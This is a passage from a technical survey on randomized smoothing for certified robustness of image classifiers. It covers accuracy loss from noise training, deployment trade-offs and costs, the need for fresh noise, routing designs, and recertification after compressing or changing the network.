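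For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the threshold is 27.7. The possible images form a cube with sides of length 1, whose corners are also √3072/2 ≈ 27.7 from its centre. A ball around mid-grey would therefore have to contain essentially every possible image to survive smoothing. Balls with radii above the threshold shrink sharply. In high dimensions, noise is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so a noisy copy of a point at distance s from the ball's centre is about √(s² + σ²d) from that centre. The copy stays inside a ball of radius r only if s is below √(r² − σ²d). A ball of radius 30 therefore shrinks to a radius of about 11.5.

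These thresholds assume two classes. With three or more, a class can win without a majority, so the smoothed classifier may still predict a small region's class if the votes from outside the region are split among several classes. CERTIFY would abstain there because it requires a majority.

The regions of a trained network are presumably neither slabs nor balls, but smoothing shrinks regions of many shapes. At the tip of a right-angled corner formed by two flat boundaries, only a quarter of the noisy copies land inside, so smoothing cuts the corner back. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that bounded regions and regions open on one side both shrink, even if a point counts as still belonging to a class whenever that class gets at least 1/c of the votes, where c is the number of classes. No class can win with less, so this criterion overstates how much of the region survives.

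Some classes occupy smaller regions than others, so shrinking the regions should lower accuracy by different amounts across classes. Mohapatra and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with noise, smoothing them at the same σ and measuring each class's accuracy.

| σ | Weakest class | Strongest class | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
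| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 82% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 21% | 73% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 1% | 41% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

In the last column, a misclassified image has radius zero. More noise keeps raising the average radius of the images g gets right, but beyond σ = 0.5 the growing number of errors cancels the gain. At σ = 1.0, accuracy is lowest for "cat", at about 22%. An overall disagreement rate can hide differences this large between classes, so a separate disagreement table for each class would be useful.

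The accuracy figures combine the effects of noise training and smoothing, so they don't prove that shrinking under the vote is the whole cause. Mohapatra and colleagues also construct a case where the training causes the errors. One class sits at a single point on a line, most of the other class lies close by on one side, and a small remainder lies far away on the other side. If the line is scaled to length 1, noise training at σ of about 0.7 or more misclassifies the large nearby group.

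### An ordinarily trained network fails on noisy copies

If f has never seen noisy images, g is usually far less accurate than f. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* proposes a substitute for sampling that needs less computation, and it includes recent figures for standard smoothing as a baseline. These figures are the share of images that CERTIFY classified correctly, at any radius, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies.

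| Base network | Without noise training | With noise training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 8.4% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.4% | 56.5% |

With noise training, ViT-B/16's accuracy is almost the same as the 57% that Cohen and colleagues got by smoothing a ResNet-50, even though ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a very different architecture. The 8.4% accuracy is below the 10% that random guessing would give on CIFAR-10, which is possible because abstentions count as errors.

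When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 98% on one class and zero on more than three quarters of the classes. This suggests that the base network assigns almost every noisy image to the same class. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 was enough to lower the accuracy on the median class from 78% to 10%.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network f is right on roughly 90% of clean images. If CERTIFY is right on 8.4%, then on about 80% of images f returns the correct class and CERTIFY does not. In the disagreement table, these images would fall in the "only f right" row or among the abstentions. Training the network with noise can fix this, as can placing a denoiser before it.

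### A noise-trained network seldom sees clean images

Noisy copies lie so far from their originals that noise training includes almost no inputs close to a clean image. f may still classify clean images well, since they show the same objects more clearly, but the training loss does not directly reward this. f can misclassify clean images that g gets right, which raises the count in the "only g right" row too.

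Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, varied noise training and smoothing separately to measure how much each contributes. On MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet, they compared smoothed networks trained with and without noise, using 10,000 copies per image for smoothing. They also ran the noise-trained networks without smoothing. The smoothed networks' accuracy collapsed at a lower noise level σ when they were trained without noise. With noise training, smoothed accuracy still fell steadily as σ increased.

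The noise-trained networks also resisted attacks fairly well without smoothing. At low noise levels, their accuracy under a standard attack was comparable to that of the smoothed classifiers under an attack designed for smoothing. These results cover only specific attacks of 20 steps each and do not certify f.

Gao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with random labels, repeating the experiment 30 times. A network trained without noise memorized the labels and reached 100% accuracy on its training images. Training with more noise lowered this accuracy, and the drop is the loss due to noise training. Adding the vote lowered it further at every noise level, and this second drop is the loss due to smoothing. So f was right more often than g on clean training images, even though f had trained on noise. Random labels are an extreme case because neighbouring images share a label only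 by chance, so the result is weak evidence of how large either loss is on real labels.

Gao and colleagues explain the training loss with a simple model where each training point spreads its label over its surroundings, weighted by the noise density. Every location takes the label with the largest total weight. Above some noise level, an isolated point's neighbours outweigh it, and the model can no longer label it correctly. In their example, one of nine points has a different label from the rest. Noise within a radius of 1/8 leaves all nine labels intact, while noise within a radius of 2 changes that point's label to match the others.

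### When noise training helps

Pal and Sulam (2023) prove in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* that noise training makes the smoothed classifier g less accurate for some data distributions. They consider two classes and assume that training, with or without noise, finds the best possible classifier for its training distribution. If the regions of one class are balls that lie far apart, noise training shrinks each ball and smoothing shrinks it further, so the most accurate g comes from training without noise.

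The result reverses when regions of the same class lie close together. Pal and Sulam show this with two intervals on a line, and the following illustrative numbers reproduce their argument. Class A occupies two intervals of length 1, separated by a gap of length 0.2. Class B occupies the gap and the rest of the line. The inputs are spread evenly over the two intervals and the gap, a total length of 2.2. The smoothing noise is uniform, up to 2.1 in either direction.

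- Without noise training, f is right everywhere. But the noise covers a range of 4.2, of which A occupies at most 2.0, so g returns B for every input. It is wrong on both intervals, and f and g disagree on 2.0/2.2, or 91%, of the inputs.
- Now train with uniform noise of up to 0.3 in either direction. In the gap, two thirds of the noisy training points come from A, so f learns to return A there too. The two intervals merge into one of length 2.2, which is more than half of 4.2. g therefore returns A for every input, apart from ties at the two ends. f and g now agree, and both are wrong only in the gap, on 9% of the inputs.

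Training with noise made f less accurate on clean inputs, but it made g much more accurate and removed the disagreement between them. If the gap were longer than 0.3, this training noise would not fill it, and smoothing would again erase both intervals.

Pal and Sulam call the distance between regions of the same class the interference distance. In simulations with circular regions scattered over a square of side 100, training with noise never helped when this distance was 3. At smaller distances, it helped once the smoothing noise was large enough. They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many noise levels between 0 and 1, and smoothed each network at various levels in the same range. Training with some noise always gave g a lower error than training with none, which suggests that real images resemble the simulations with closely packed regions. They didn't measure the distances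 between regions directly, so this explanation is a conjecture.

The best training noise in these experiments did not always equal the smoothing noise. Cohen and colleagues found that matching the two worked best, but they measured certified accuracy at a single smoothing level, while Pal and Sulam measured ordinary accuracy on a finer grid of training levels. Someone who wants f and g to agree can also vary the training noise, making a new disagreement table for each value.

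### Consistency training does not make f and g agree

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) adds a penalty to the training loss when f gives different outputs on different noisy copies of the same image. This makes f's outputs more consistent under noise, and if they agree on the correct class, p_A rises and the certified radius grows. The penalty does not directly target disagreement between f and the smoothed classifier.

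The clean image is not one of those noisy copies, so the penalty doesn't depend on f(x). The altered CIFAR-10 network from the previous section returns A on practically every noisy copy of x and B at x itself, so its consistency penalty would be close to zero even though f(x) and g(x) differ. Consistency training could still bring f and g closer in practice if what f learns from noisy copies carries over to clean images. Comparing disagreement tables from before and after training would show whether it does. To target the disagreement directly, a loss would have to penalize the distance between f's output on the clean image and its outputs on the noisy copies. That loss would encourage agreement only on the training images, so finding the rate on new images would still require counting disagreements there.

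## Choosing what to run in deployment

Nobody can evaluate g exactly, so a service has to run either the base network f or an approximation of g. Each option keeps a different part of the guarantee, and the options that keep more of it require more computation.

### Options, costs and guarantees

Cohen and colleagues timed their procedures on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Classifying an image from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, and certifying one with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Both work out to at most 0.0015 seconds per pass through the network when the passes run in batches.

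In the table, R is the certified radius at the clean image. The adversary may have perturbed the image before the service receives it. The router sends some inputs to a smoothed classifier and the rest to an ordinary network.

| What runs | Passes per image | Seconds per image | Guarantee that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| f alone, without noise | 1 | about 0.0015 | None |
| f on one noisy copy | 1 | about 0.0015 | A minimum probability of returning the certified class, which falls to one half at distance R |
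| Majority vote without abstention | 100 | 0.15 | A minimum probability of returning the certified class, close to 1 except near R |
| PREDICT | 100 | 0.15 | Returns a class other than g's with probability at most α, but may abstain |
| PREDICT | 10,000 | 15 | As above, with fewer abstentions |
| CERTIFY on every query | 100,100 | 110 | With probability at least 1 − α, g returns the reported class everywhere within the reported radius of the received image |
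| Router with a smoothed selector | Two votes and one ordinary pass | At least as much as one vote | As for PREDICT or CERTIFY on the smoothed route, and no radius on the other |

For a service with a million queries a day, running f alone takes about 25 minutes of GPU time, and voting over 100 noisy copies of each query takes 42 hours. Running CERTIFY on every query would occupy about 1,270 GPUs full-time. Newer hardware lowers all these figures, but their ratios stay roughly the same. Surrogates can reduce the computation needed for sampling, but they change what the guarantee covers.

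Most services can run CERTIFY once, on a labelled test set, to measure certified accuracy, and use PREDICT to answer queries. With 100 noisy copies of each image at σ = 0.25, PREDICT correctly classified 65% of the ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues tested.

A deployer can start with 100 copies and use more only after an abstention. At the ImageNet abstention rates of 12%, 4% and 1%, trying 100, then 1,000, then 10,000 fresh copies takes 620 copies per image on average, or just under a second, and leaves about 1% of images without a prediction. Three attempts give three chances of error, so each should use α/3. An adversary can slow this scheme down by submitting images with close votes, since each one may use all 11,100 copies and take about 17 seconds.

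### Votes near the edge of the certified radius

Suppose p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, so R = 1.16. If an adversary moves the image by 1.0, g still returns the certified class A. But the share of noisy copies that f labels A can be as low as Φ(2.33 − 2.0) = 0.63, so a single noisy pass can return the wrong class up to 37% of the time. At distance 1.1, which is still inside the radius, the share can be as low as 0.55.

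The number of votes for A follows a binomial distribution, which gives the failure rates below. These rates are for the worst-case share, with a single rival class getting all the other votes and a coin toss settling ties. PREDICT uses α = 0.001.

| Procedure | Distance 1.0 | Distance 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy pass | wrong 37% of the time | wrong 45% |
| Vote of 100 copies | wrong 0.5% | wrong 16% |
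| Vote of 1,000 copies | wrong about once in 10^16 | wrong 0.07% |
| PREDICT, 100 copies | abstains 78% | abstains 99% |
| PREDICT, 1,000 copies | almost never abstains | abstains 56% |

PREDICT turns nearly all wrong answers into abstentions. At distance 1.1 with 100 copies, it returns the wrong class about once in 100,000 queries. A vote without abstention lacks this protection, so an adversary can submit the same image repeatedly until it gets a wrong answer. If each vote is wrong 16% of the time, ten attempts produce at least one wrong answer 82% of the time.

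The failure rates are lower if several classes share the errors. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* bounds a class's share under perturbation from above as well as below. In this notation, a class with share p at the clean image has a share of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ) after a perturbation δ. If ten rivals each have 0.1% of the votes at x, none of them can exceed 14% at distance 1.0. A vote of 100 copies would then almost never pick the wrong class, but a single noisy pass could still be wrong 37% of the time.

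A deployer who wants a majority vote to be reliable can claim a smaller radius, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. A vote of 100 copies returns A at least 99.9% of the time if A's share is at least 0.655. In the worst case, the share falls to that level at distance R − 0.4σ. For 1,000 copies, the required share is about 0.549 and the distance is R − 0.12σ. In the example, the radius shrinks from 1.16 to 0.96 with 100 copies and to 1.10 with 1,000. The reduction depends on the noise level and the number of copies but not on R.

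### Why the noise has to be fresh

All these failure rates assume that the service draws new noise for each query and that the adversary chooses the perturbation without knowing it. An engineer might instead store 100 noise vectors and reuse them, perhaps to make answers repeatable. The service then computes

h(x) = the majority class among f(x + ε₁), …, f(x + ε₁₀₀),

where the vectors ε₁ to ε₁₀₀ never change. This h is a deterministic classifier, different from both f and g, and g's certificate does not cover it.

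The guarantee for PREDICT is a probability over the noise it draws. If a single perturbation is fixed before the stored vectors are drawn, the failure rates above still hold over that draw. But an adversary who knows the vectors can search through many perturbations for one that defeats them. Such a perturbation can exist even when the failure probability for each perturbation is small.

With a single stored vector, h(x) is f(x + ε₁), which can be a weak defense. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to bound the distance from a noisy image to the nearest error. If f errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of x, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, this distance is 1.16, the same as R. So for any f with this error rate, an adversary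 who knows the stored vector has a successful perturbation of length at most about 1.16 for at least half of all possible vectors.

More stored vectors should make an adversarial perturbation harder to find, because it has to change most of the votes, but neither of Cohen and colleagues' guarantees gives a radius for h. The attack that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed classifiers also suits this setting. It estimates the direction of each step from a set of noise samples, and reuses the same samples at every step to keep the search stable. When the noise is stored, the adversary can use the service's own vectors as those samples, which would only approximate the service's votes if it drew fresh noise.

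A deployer who needs repeatable answers for an audit can draw a fresh random seed for each query and log it afterwards. Anyone with the log can then reproduce the answer, but an adversary cannot know the noise in advance.

### What certifying each query adds

Running CERTIFY on a query gives a radius around the received image, which an adversary may already have perturbed. In the example, the clean image has a radius of 1.16, but after a perturbation of length 1.0, the radius at the received image may be only 0.16. That is too small to reach the clean image, so the result does not guarantee that g returns the same class for both images.

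If the deployer assumes that adversaries can move an image by at most 1.0, and CERTIFY returns a radius above 1.0 for the received image, then g gives the original image the same class. A service could accept only answers with a radius above 1.0 and send the rest to a person. An accepted answer may still be wrong, because g may misclassify the original too.

This test needs far fewer than 100,000 copies. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires p_A to be at least Φ(2) = 0.977. If p_A were lower, 301 copies would all agree with probability below 0.001, so a unanimous vote of 301 copies is enough. Including the first 100 copies, which are used to pick the class, the test takes about 0.6 seconds. The deployer has to fix the number of copies in advance, because drawing more until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence bound. Even then, at α = 0.001, a million certificates a day could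 include up to 1,000 false ones on average.

### The case for running f alone

Running f alone takes a hundredth of the compute of a vote over 100 noisy copies of the input. There is also evidence that trained networks perform far better than the counterexample in which f is wrong throughout the certified ball.

For a linear network, the certified radius is also the distance to f's nearest error. If f errs on a share μ = 1 − p_A of noisy copies, that distance is

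d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear network with a 1% error rate under noise at σ = 0.1. Its nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image, while the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, are about 5.5 away. An error can therefore be more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy copy without a strangely shaped decision boundary.

Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which f errs on 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly shifts the image in the direction that most increases the network's loss, within a set perturbation size. The networks included ordinary and noise-trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples.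 For most images, the distance to the error that PGD found was close to the linear prediction. If a deployed f follows the formula, its nearest error lies at roughly the certified radius of g.

The formula does not give a certificate, because it is exact only for linear networks. For other networks, the distances in the experiment come from an attack, and a better attack might find closer errors. The formula's predictions can also be misleading, as they were for one ImageNet photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle, so the formula predicted a poodle error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found a poodle error at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the network returned "indri", a kind of lemur. The formula would have predicted that error only if the network had labelled 38% of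 the noisy copies as indri.

The isoperimetric inequality holds for every network, but it only gives an upper limit on the distance from noisy images to errors. A high error rate under noise therefore proves that many noisy images are close to errors, but a low rate doesn't prove that the clean image is far from them.

Training can also change noise tolerance and adversarial robustness by different amounts. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, noise training had the larger effect on the noise level a network could tolerate, while adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance to the nearest error found. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did no better under noise. For a noise-trained f, the formula may overestimate the distance to the nearest error, because noise training improves the noise tolerance used in the formula more than it improves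 that distance.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a larger benefit in a controlled, synthetic image task. When they allowed only adversarial examples that could have come from the task's image distribution, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true class boundary. Their training approximated an unlimited supply of data, which a deployer does not have. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with noise of σ = 0.15, a network classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

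Accuracy under noise is still a useful screening test for f. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had appeared to work because they kept the usual attacks from finding errors. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A deployer can run this check with little computation and treat a poor result as a warning, but a good result does not establish that f is robust.

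### Accuracy under attack

Attacking f and g at the same perturbation size gives a more direct comparison. Gao and colleagues did this and found that noise-trained networks were comparably robust with and without smoothing. They used perturbations of length 0.25 to 2.0 on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet, and 1.5 to 5.0 on MNIST. In some of their plots, the two accuracy curves almost overlap at low or high noise levels.

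Two classifiers with the same accuracy under attack can have different guarantees. An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, while certification gives a lower limit for g. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' best smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 43%, and Salman and colleagues raised this to 58%. At radius 1.0, the figures are 22% and 38%. If both f and Cohen and colleagues' g kept 50% accuracy under some attack of length 0.5, g's true robust accuracy would be between 43% and 50%, while f's could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

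The attack also has to suit its target. With a single noise sample, Salman and colleagues' attack on smoothed classifiers was less effective than an ordinary PGD attack on the base network, but it grew stronger with more samples, up to about 128. Testing g with too few samples would make smoothing look better than it is. A perturbation designed to fool f may fail against g even when another perturbation of the same length would succeed.

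Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) give an example of such a failure in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*. They perturbed one ImageNet image until it reached the decision boundary of an unsmoothed ResNet-50, then continued in the same direction. The smoothed classifier didn't change its answer until the image had moved about 4.0 further. Its nearest boundary may have been closer than that, because the attack chose its direction to fool the unsmoothed network.

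Recent measurements also tend to favour smoothing, though not against the most demanding attacks. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a base model with a majority vote over 20 noisy copies of each input at σ = 0.25. It generated the attacks by running PGD on a separate surrogate model, so they did not exploit the base model's own gradients. Among inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, smoothing lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points on one dataset and 3.6 on another. That is a modest gain for twenty times the computation, and a direct attack could produce a different result.

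*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) reports that an undefended pretrained classifier for radar images loses accuracy rapidly as PGD perturbations grow. The benefit of randomized smoothing is less consistent and depends on the noise level. Results for an undefended network are weak evidence about a noise-trained f, for which Gao and colleagues' comparison is more relevant. A deployer considering f alone should attack that network directly, with perturbations of the length the certificate for g covers.

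### Settings that certify well and settings that defend well

Maho and colleagues found that the smoothing settings that work best as a practical defence differ sharply from those that give large certificates. They tested ImageNet classifiers on 200 images against three black-box attacks, which use only the returned class, and allowed up to 2,000 queries per image. The average perturbation the attacks needed was at least 30 times the certified radius.

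Large certified radii require many copies and a high noise level. But against these attacks, votes with fewer copies were more robust, and a high noise level lowered accuracy without adding much protection. Smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy by 3% at σ = 0.05 and by 12% at σ = 0.15. A noise-trained network smoothed at σ = 0.25 also lost about 12%, and it was no more robust than the ordinary network smoothed at σ = 0.15. Against RayS, one of the three attacks, the smoothed noise-trained network was less robust than the unsmoothed ordinary ResNet-50.

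Fewer copies helped because each attack uses binary search to find a point on the boundary between two classes. Near the boundary, a vote of a few copies gives different answers on repeated queries, so the search often ends in the wrong place and the later steps that rely on that point also go wrong. RayS depends less on locating the boundary precisely, and small votes hindered it less than the other two attacks.

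Random answers also complicate the definition of a successful attack. Maho and colleagues call a perturbed image adversarial at level P if, with probability at least P, the sampled vote returns a class other than g's answer for the original image. To succeed reliably, an attacker has to go beyond R. By the same calculation as before, fooling a vote of 100 copies 99.9% of the time requires a perturbation of at least R + 0.4σ. If one success is enough, the attacker can stay inside R and try repeatedly.

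The two goals lead to different certificates. At α = 0.001, the largest radius CERTIFY can report is 0.075 with σ = 0.05 and 100 copies, and 0.95 with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies. Maho and colleagues' results support the smaller settings only against attackers who rely on this kind of search. An attacker could submit boundary points several times and average the answers, or obtain f's weights and attack it directly. A deployer who chooses few copies because of these results is relying on an empirical defence and should describe it as one.

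### Sending some inputs to an unsmoothed network

Smoothing lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so a deployer may want to use it only where it helps. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, propose ACES, which uses a selector to choose, for each input, between a smoothed classifier and an accurate unsmoothed network called the core network.

An adversary could alter an image just enough that the selector sends it to the core network, and exploit that network's weaknesses, without changing the smoothed classifier's answer. Horváth and colleagues therefore smooth the selector too. For each noisy copy of the image, the selector computes the entropy of the output of the smoothed classifier's base network, which is low when the network concentrates its probability on one class. The selector votes for the smoothed classifier if the entropy is below a threshold θ, and for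 the core network otherwise.

Certification treats the selector's choice and the class as two separate votes:

1. If the selector reliably chooses the smoothed classifier, ACES returns that classifier's class. The certified radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the class's radius.
2. If the selector reliably chooses the core network, ACES returns the core network's class with radius zero.
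3. If the selector's vote is too close, ACES returns a class only when the smoothed classifier and the core network agree on it, again with radius zero. Otherwise it abstains.

Each vote uses a failure probability of α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α. For example, with σ = 0.5, a selector share of 0.95 gives a radius of 0.82 and a class share of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16, so ACES can certify 0.82, the smaller of the two.

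On ImageNet, Horváth and colleagues combined a ResNet-50 smoothed at σ = 0.5 with an EfficientNet-B7 as the core network. Changing θ changes how many images the smoothed ResNet-50 classifies.

| Threshold θ | Images reliably sent to the smoothed classifier | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% |
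| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

At θ = 0.1, the router's ordinary accuracy is 80.0%, almost 23 points higher than when every image is smoothed, but its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 falls from 42.2% to 28.2%. The 80.0% is measured without an attack, so a deployer cannot promise it under attack. For 51.8% of the images, the router's answer is correct without an attack but has no certificate at radius 1.0. Many of those answers come from the core network, which Horváth and colleagues describe as accurate but not robust.

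The router saves little computation, because the service has to take the selector's vote before choosing a route. When the selector uses the same base network as the smoothed classifier, one set of noisy passes can supply both votes. Certifying and predicting 500 ImageNet images took Horváth and colleagues about 23.8 hours on one GPU, or nearly three minutes per image, though this included results for more than 100 thresholds.

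Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, tested a selector with and without protection. Their selector is a neural network that chooses a noise level for each image instead of choosing between classifiers. Without protection, accuracy fell sharply under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 that could exploit the selector. It fell less when the selector took the median of its outputs over noisy copies of the image, a form of smoothing for numerical outputs. This protection slightly reduced accuracy on clean images.

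A simpler design runs PREDICT and uses f whenever PREDICT abstains. It has the same weakness as an unprotected selector, because an adversary can cause abstentions inside the certified radius. In the worked example, a perturbation of length 1.0 could send the image to f 78% of the time when PREDICT votes over 100 noisy copies, and f has no guarantee. A service that uses f for some answers should report which classifier produced each one, so that users do not apply g's certificate to an answer from f.

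## Keeping the certified classifier unchanged

A certificate covers one smoothed classifier g. Compressing the network, averaging its scores instead of counting votes, or adjusting the noise for each image produces a different g, so engineers can replace the certified classifier without noticing. The old radius may not hold for the new classifier.

### What defines g

Five things determine g:

- The weights of f, including the numerical precision that stores them.
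- The processing between the noisy image and the network's answer, such as a denoiser, a resizing step or a step that clips pixel values to the valid range. All of this belongs to f.
- The noise distribution. The radius formula assumes Gaussian noise that is independent in each coordinate and has the same spread in all of them.
- The noise level σ, measured on the same pixel scale as the radius.
- The rule that combines the outputs, such as counting votes or averaging confidences.

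Changing any of them produces a different classifier, which needs its own certificate. The number of copies n and the failure probability α affect how closely the sampled vote approximates g and how large a radius CERTIFY can report, but they do not change g.

If a service processes the image before adding noise, the certificate covers perturbations of the processed image, which can differ in length from perturbations of the original. Suppose a service enlarges a CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels by repeating each pixel 49 times. Every change to an original pixel appears 49 times, which makes the perturbation √49 = 7 times as long. A certified radius of 1.16 on the enlarged image is therefore a radius of only 0.17 on the original. Adding the noise before enlarging avoids this loss.

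### Compressed networks

Engineers often compress a trained network to make it run faster or fit on a small device. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, and pruning removes the smallest weights. The compressed network f′ gives the same class as f on most inputs, but it has its own vote shares and therefore its own smoothed classifier g′.

Running CERTIFY again would certify g′ at full cost. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reduce this cost by reusing the votes from g's certificate. Suppose f and f′ return different classes on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies of x. In the worst case, f returned A on all of those copies and f′ returns something else. f′ then still returns A on at least p_A − ζ of the copies, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives g′ the radius

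R′ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ),

provided that p_A − ζ is above one half. For example, if p_A is 0.95 and the networks differ on at most 1% of noisy copies, the new share is at least 0.94. At σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 0.82 to 0.78. Both smoothed classifiers return A within 0.78 of x, but between 0.78 and 0.82 only g has a guarantee.

The procedure works as follows:

1. While certifying g, store the leading class for each image, the lower bound on p_A, the random seeds that generated the noise, and f's answer on each copy.
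2. Run f′ on some of the same noisy copies and count how often it disagrees with f.
3. Compute an upper bound on ζ from that count, again with the Clopper–Pearson method.
4. Return the stored class with the radius R′, or abstain if p_A − ζ is not above one half.

The failure probabilities of the two bounds add up, so using 0.001 for each gives 0.002 in total. A test on 10,000 copies can establish that ζ is at most 1% only if f′ disagrees with f on no more than about 70 of them.

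The method saves computation because a share near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near 0.5. In Ugare and colleagues' example, estimating a share of 0.05 takes 41,500 samples, while estimating a share of 0.5 to the same precision takes 216,900. At σ = 1, their average bounds on ζ were 0.6% to 0.9% for 8-bit quantization and 0.8% to 1.0% for pruning a tenth of the weights.

Subtracting ζ reduces the certified radius most when p_A is close to 1, where Φ⁻¹ is steep. After a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies at σ = 0.5, subtracting ζ = 0.01 would reduce the radius from 1.9 to 1.16, whereas running f′ directly on 10,000 copies could certify a radius of 1.6. Ugare and colleagues therefore sample f′ directly whenever the stored bound on p_A exceeds 0.99 for CIFAR-10 or 0.995 for ImageNet.

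They compared this method with full recertification on 500 images, measuring how long each took to reach the same average certified radius. For an 8-bit ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the method cut the time from 2.91 hours to 0.71, a speedup of 4.1. For an 8-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it cut the time from 53.9 hours to 40.6, a speedup of 1.33. The next table gives average speedups from a wider set of tests with smaller samples.

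| Network | σ | 16-bit weights | 5% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.83 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.02 | 2.70 | 1.63 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 1.01 |

More noise lowers p_A, which leaves more images in the range where the method helps. Heavier pruning raises ζ, and when a fifth of the ImageNet network's weights were pruned, recertifying from scratch was faster than the method at two of the three noise levels. Recertifying from scratch also gives larger radii when the sample budget for g′ exceeds about 70% of the original sample.

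The method stores votes only for images already certified, so it can update certified accuracy on a test set but cannot certify new queries. Reusing noise is safe here, unlike in a service that answers queries, because no adversary picks the test images to suit the noise. But if an engineer tried many compressed networks on the same stored noise and kept the one with the largest radii, the failure probability of 0.002 would no longer apply to that network, which would need a check with fresh noise.

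### Votes and averaged confidences

A service that already computes the network's confidences might average them instead of counting votes, which can change the class it returns. Suppose there are two classes, and f gives A a confidence of 0.55 on 60% of the noisy copies and gives B a confidence of 0.95 on the other 40%. The averages are

A: 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35
B: 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.65.

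A wins the vote, although B has the higher average confidence. At σ = 0.5, the certificate guarantees that the vote still returns A within a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.13 around x. It does not cover a service that averages confidences, because that service returns B even at x.

Certificates also exist for averaged confidences. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) developed them in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* because a vote counts a confidence of 51% the same as one of 99%. Their simpler certificate treats the average confidence as if it were a vote share. In the example, B's average confidence is 0.65 at x and stays above one half within a distance of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.65) ≈ 0.19.

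Their stronger certificate also uses how the confidences are distributed. For any threshold, the share of copies on which B's confidence reaches that threshold behaves like a vote share, and the usual bound applies to it. In the example, B's confidence is at least 0.45 on every copy and at least 0.95 on 40% of them. At distance r from x, B's average confidence is therefore at least

0.45 + 0.5 Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.4) − r/σ).

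This stays above one half up to r ≈ 0.51. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, Kumar and colleagues' allowance for sampling error reduces the radius to about 0.40. Both certificates hold within 0.13 of x, one for a classifier that returns A and the other for one that returns B.

Delattre and colleagues describe a vote as giving the top class on each copy a weight of 1 and every other class 0. Calibration often rescales a network's confidences without changing which class comes first. This leaves the votes unchanged but can change the average confidences, so a service that averages them would need a new certificate after calibration.

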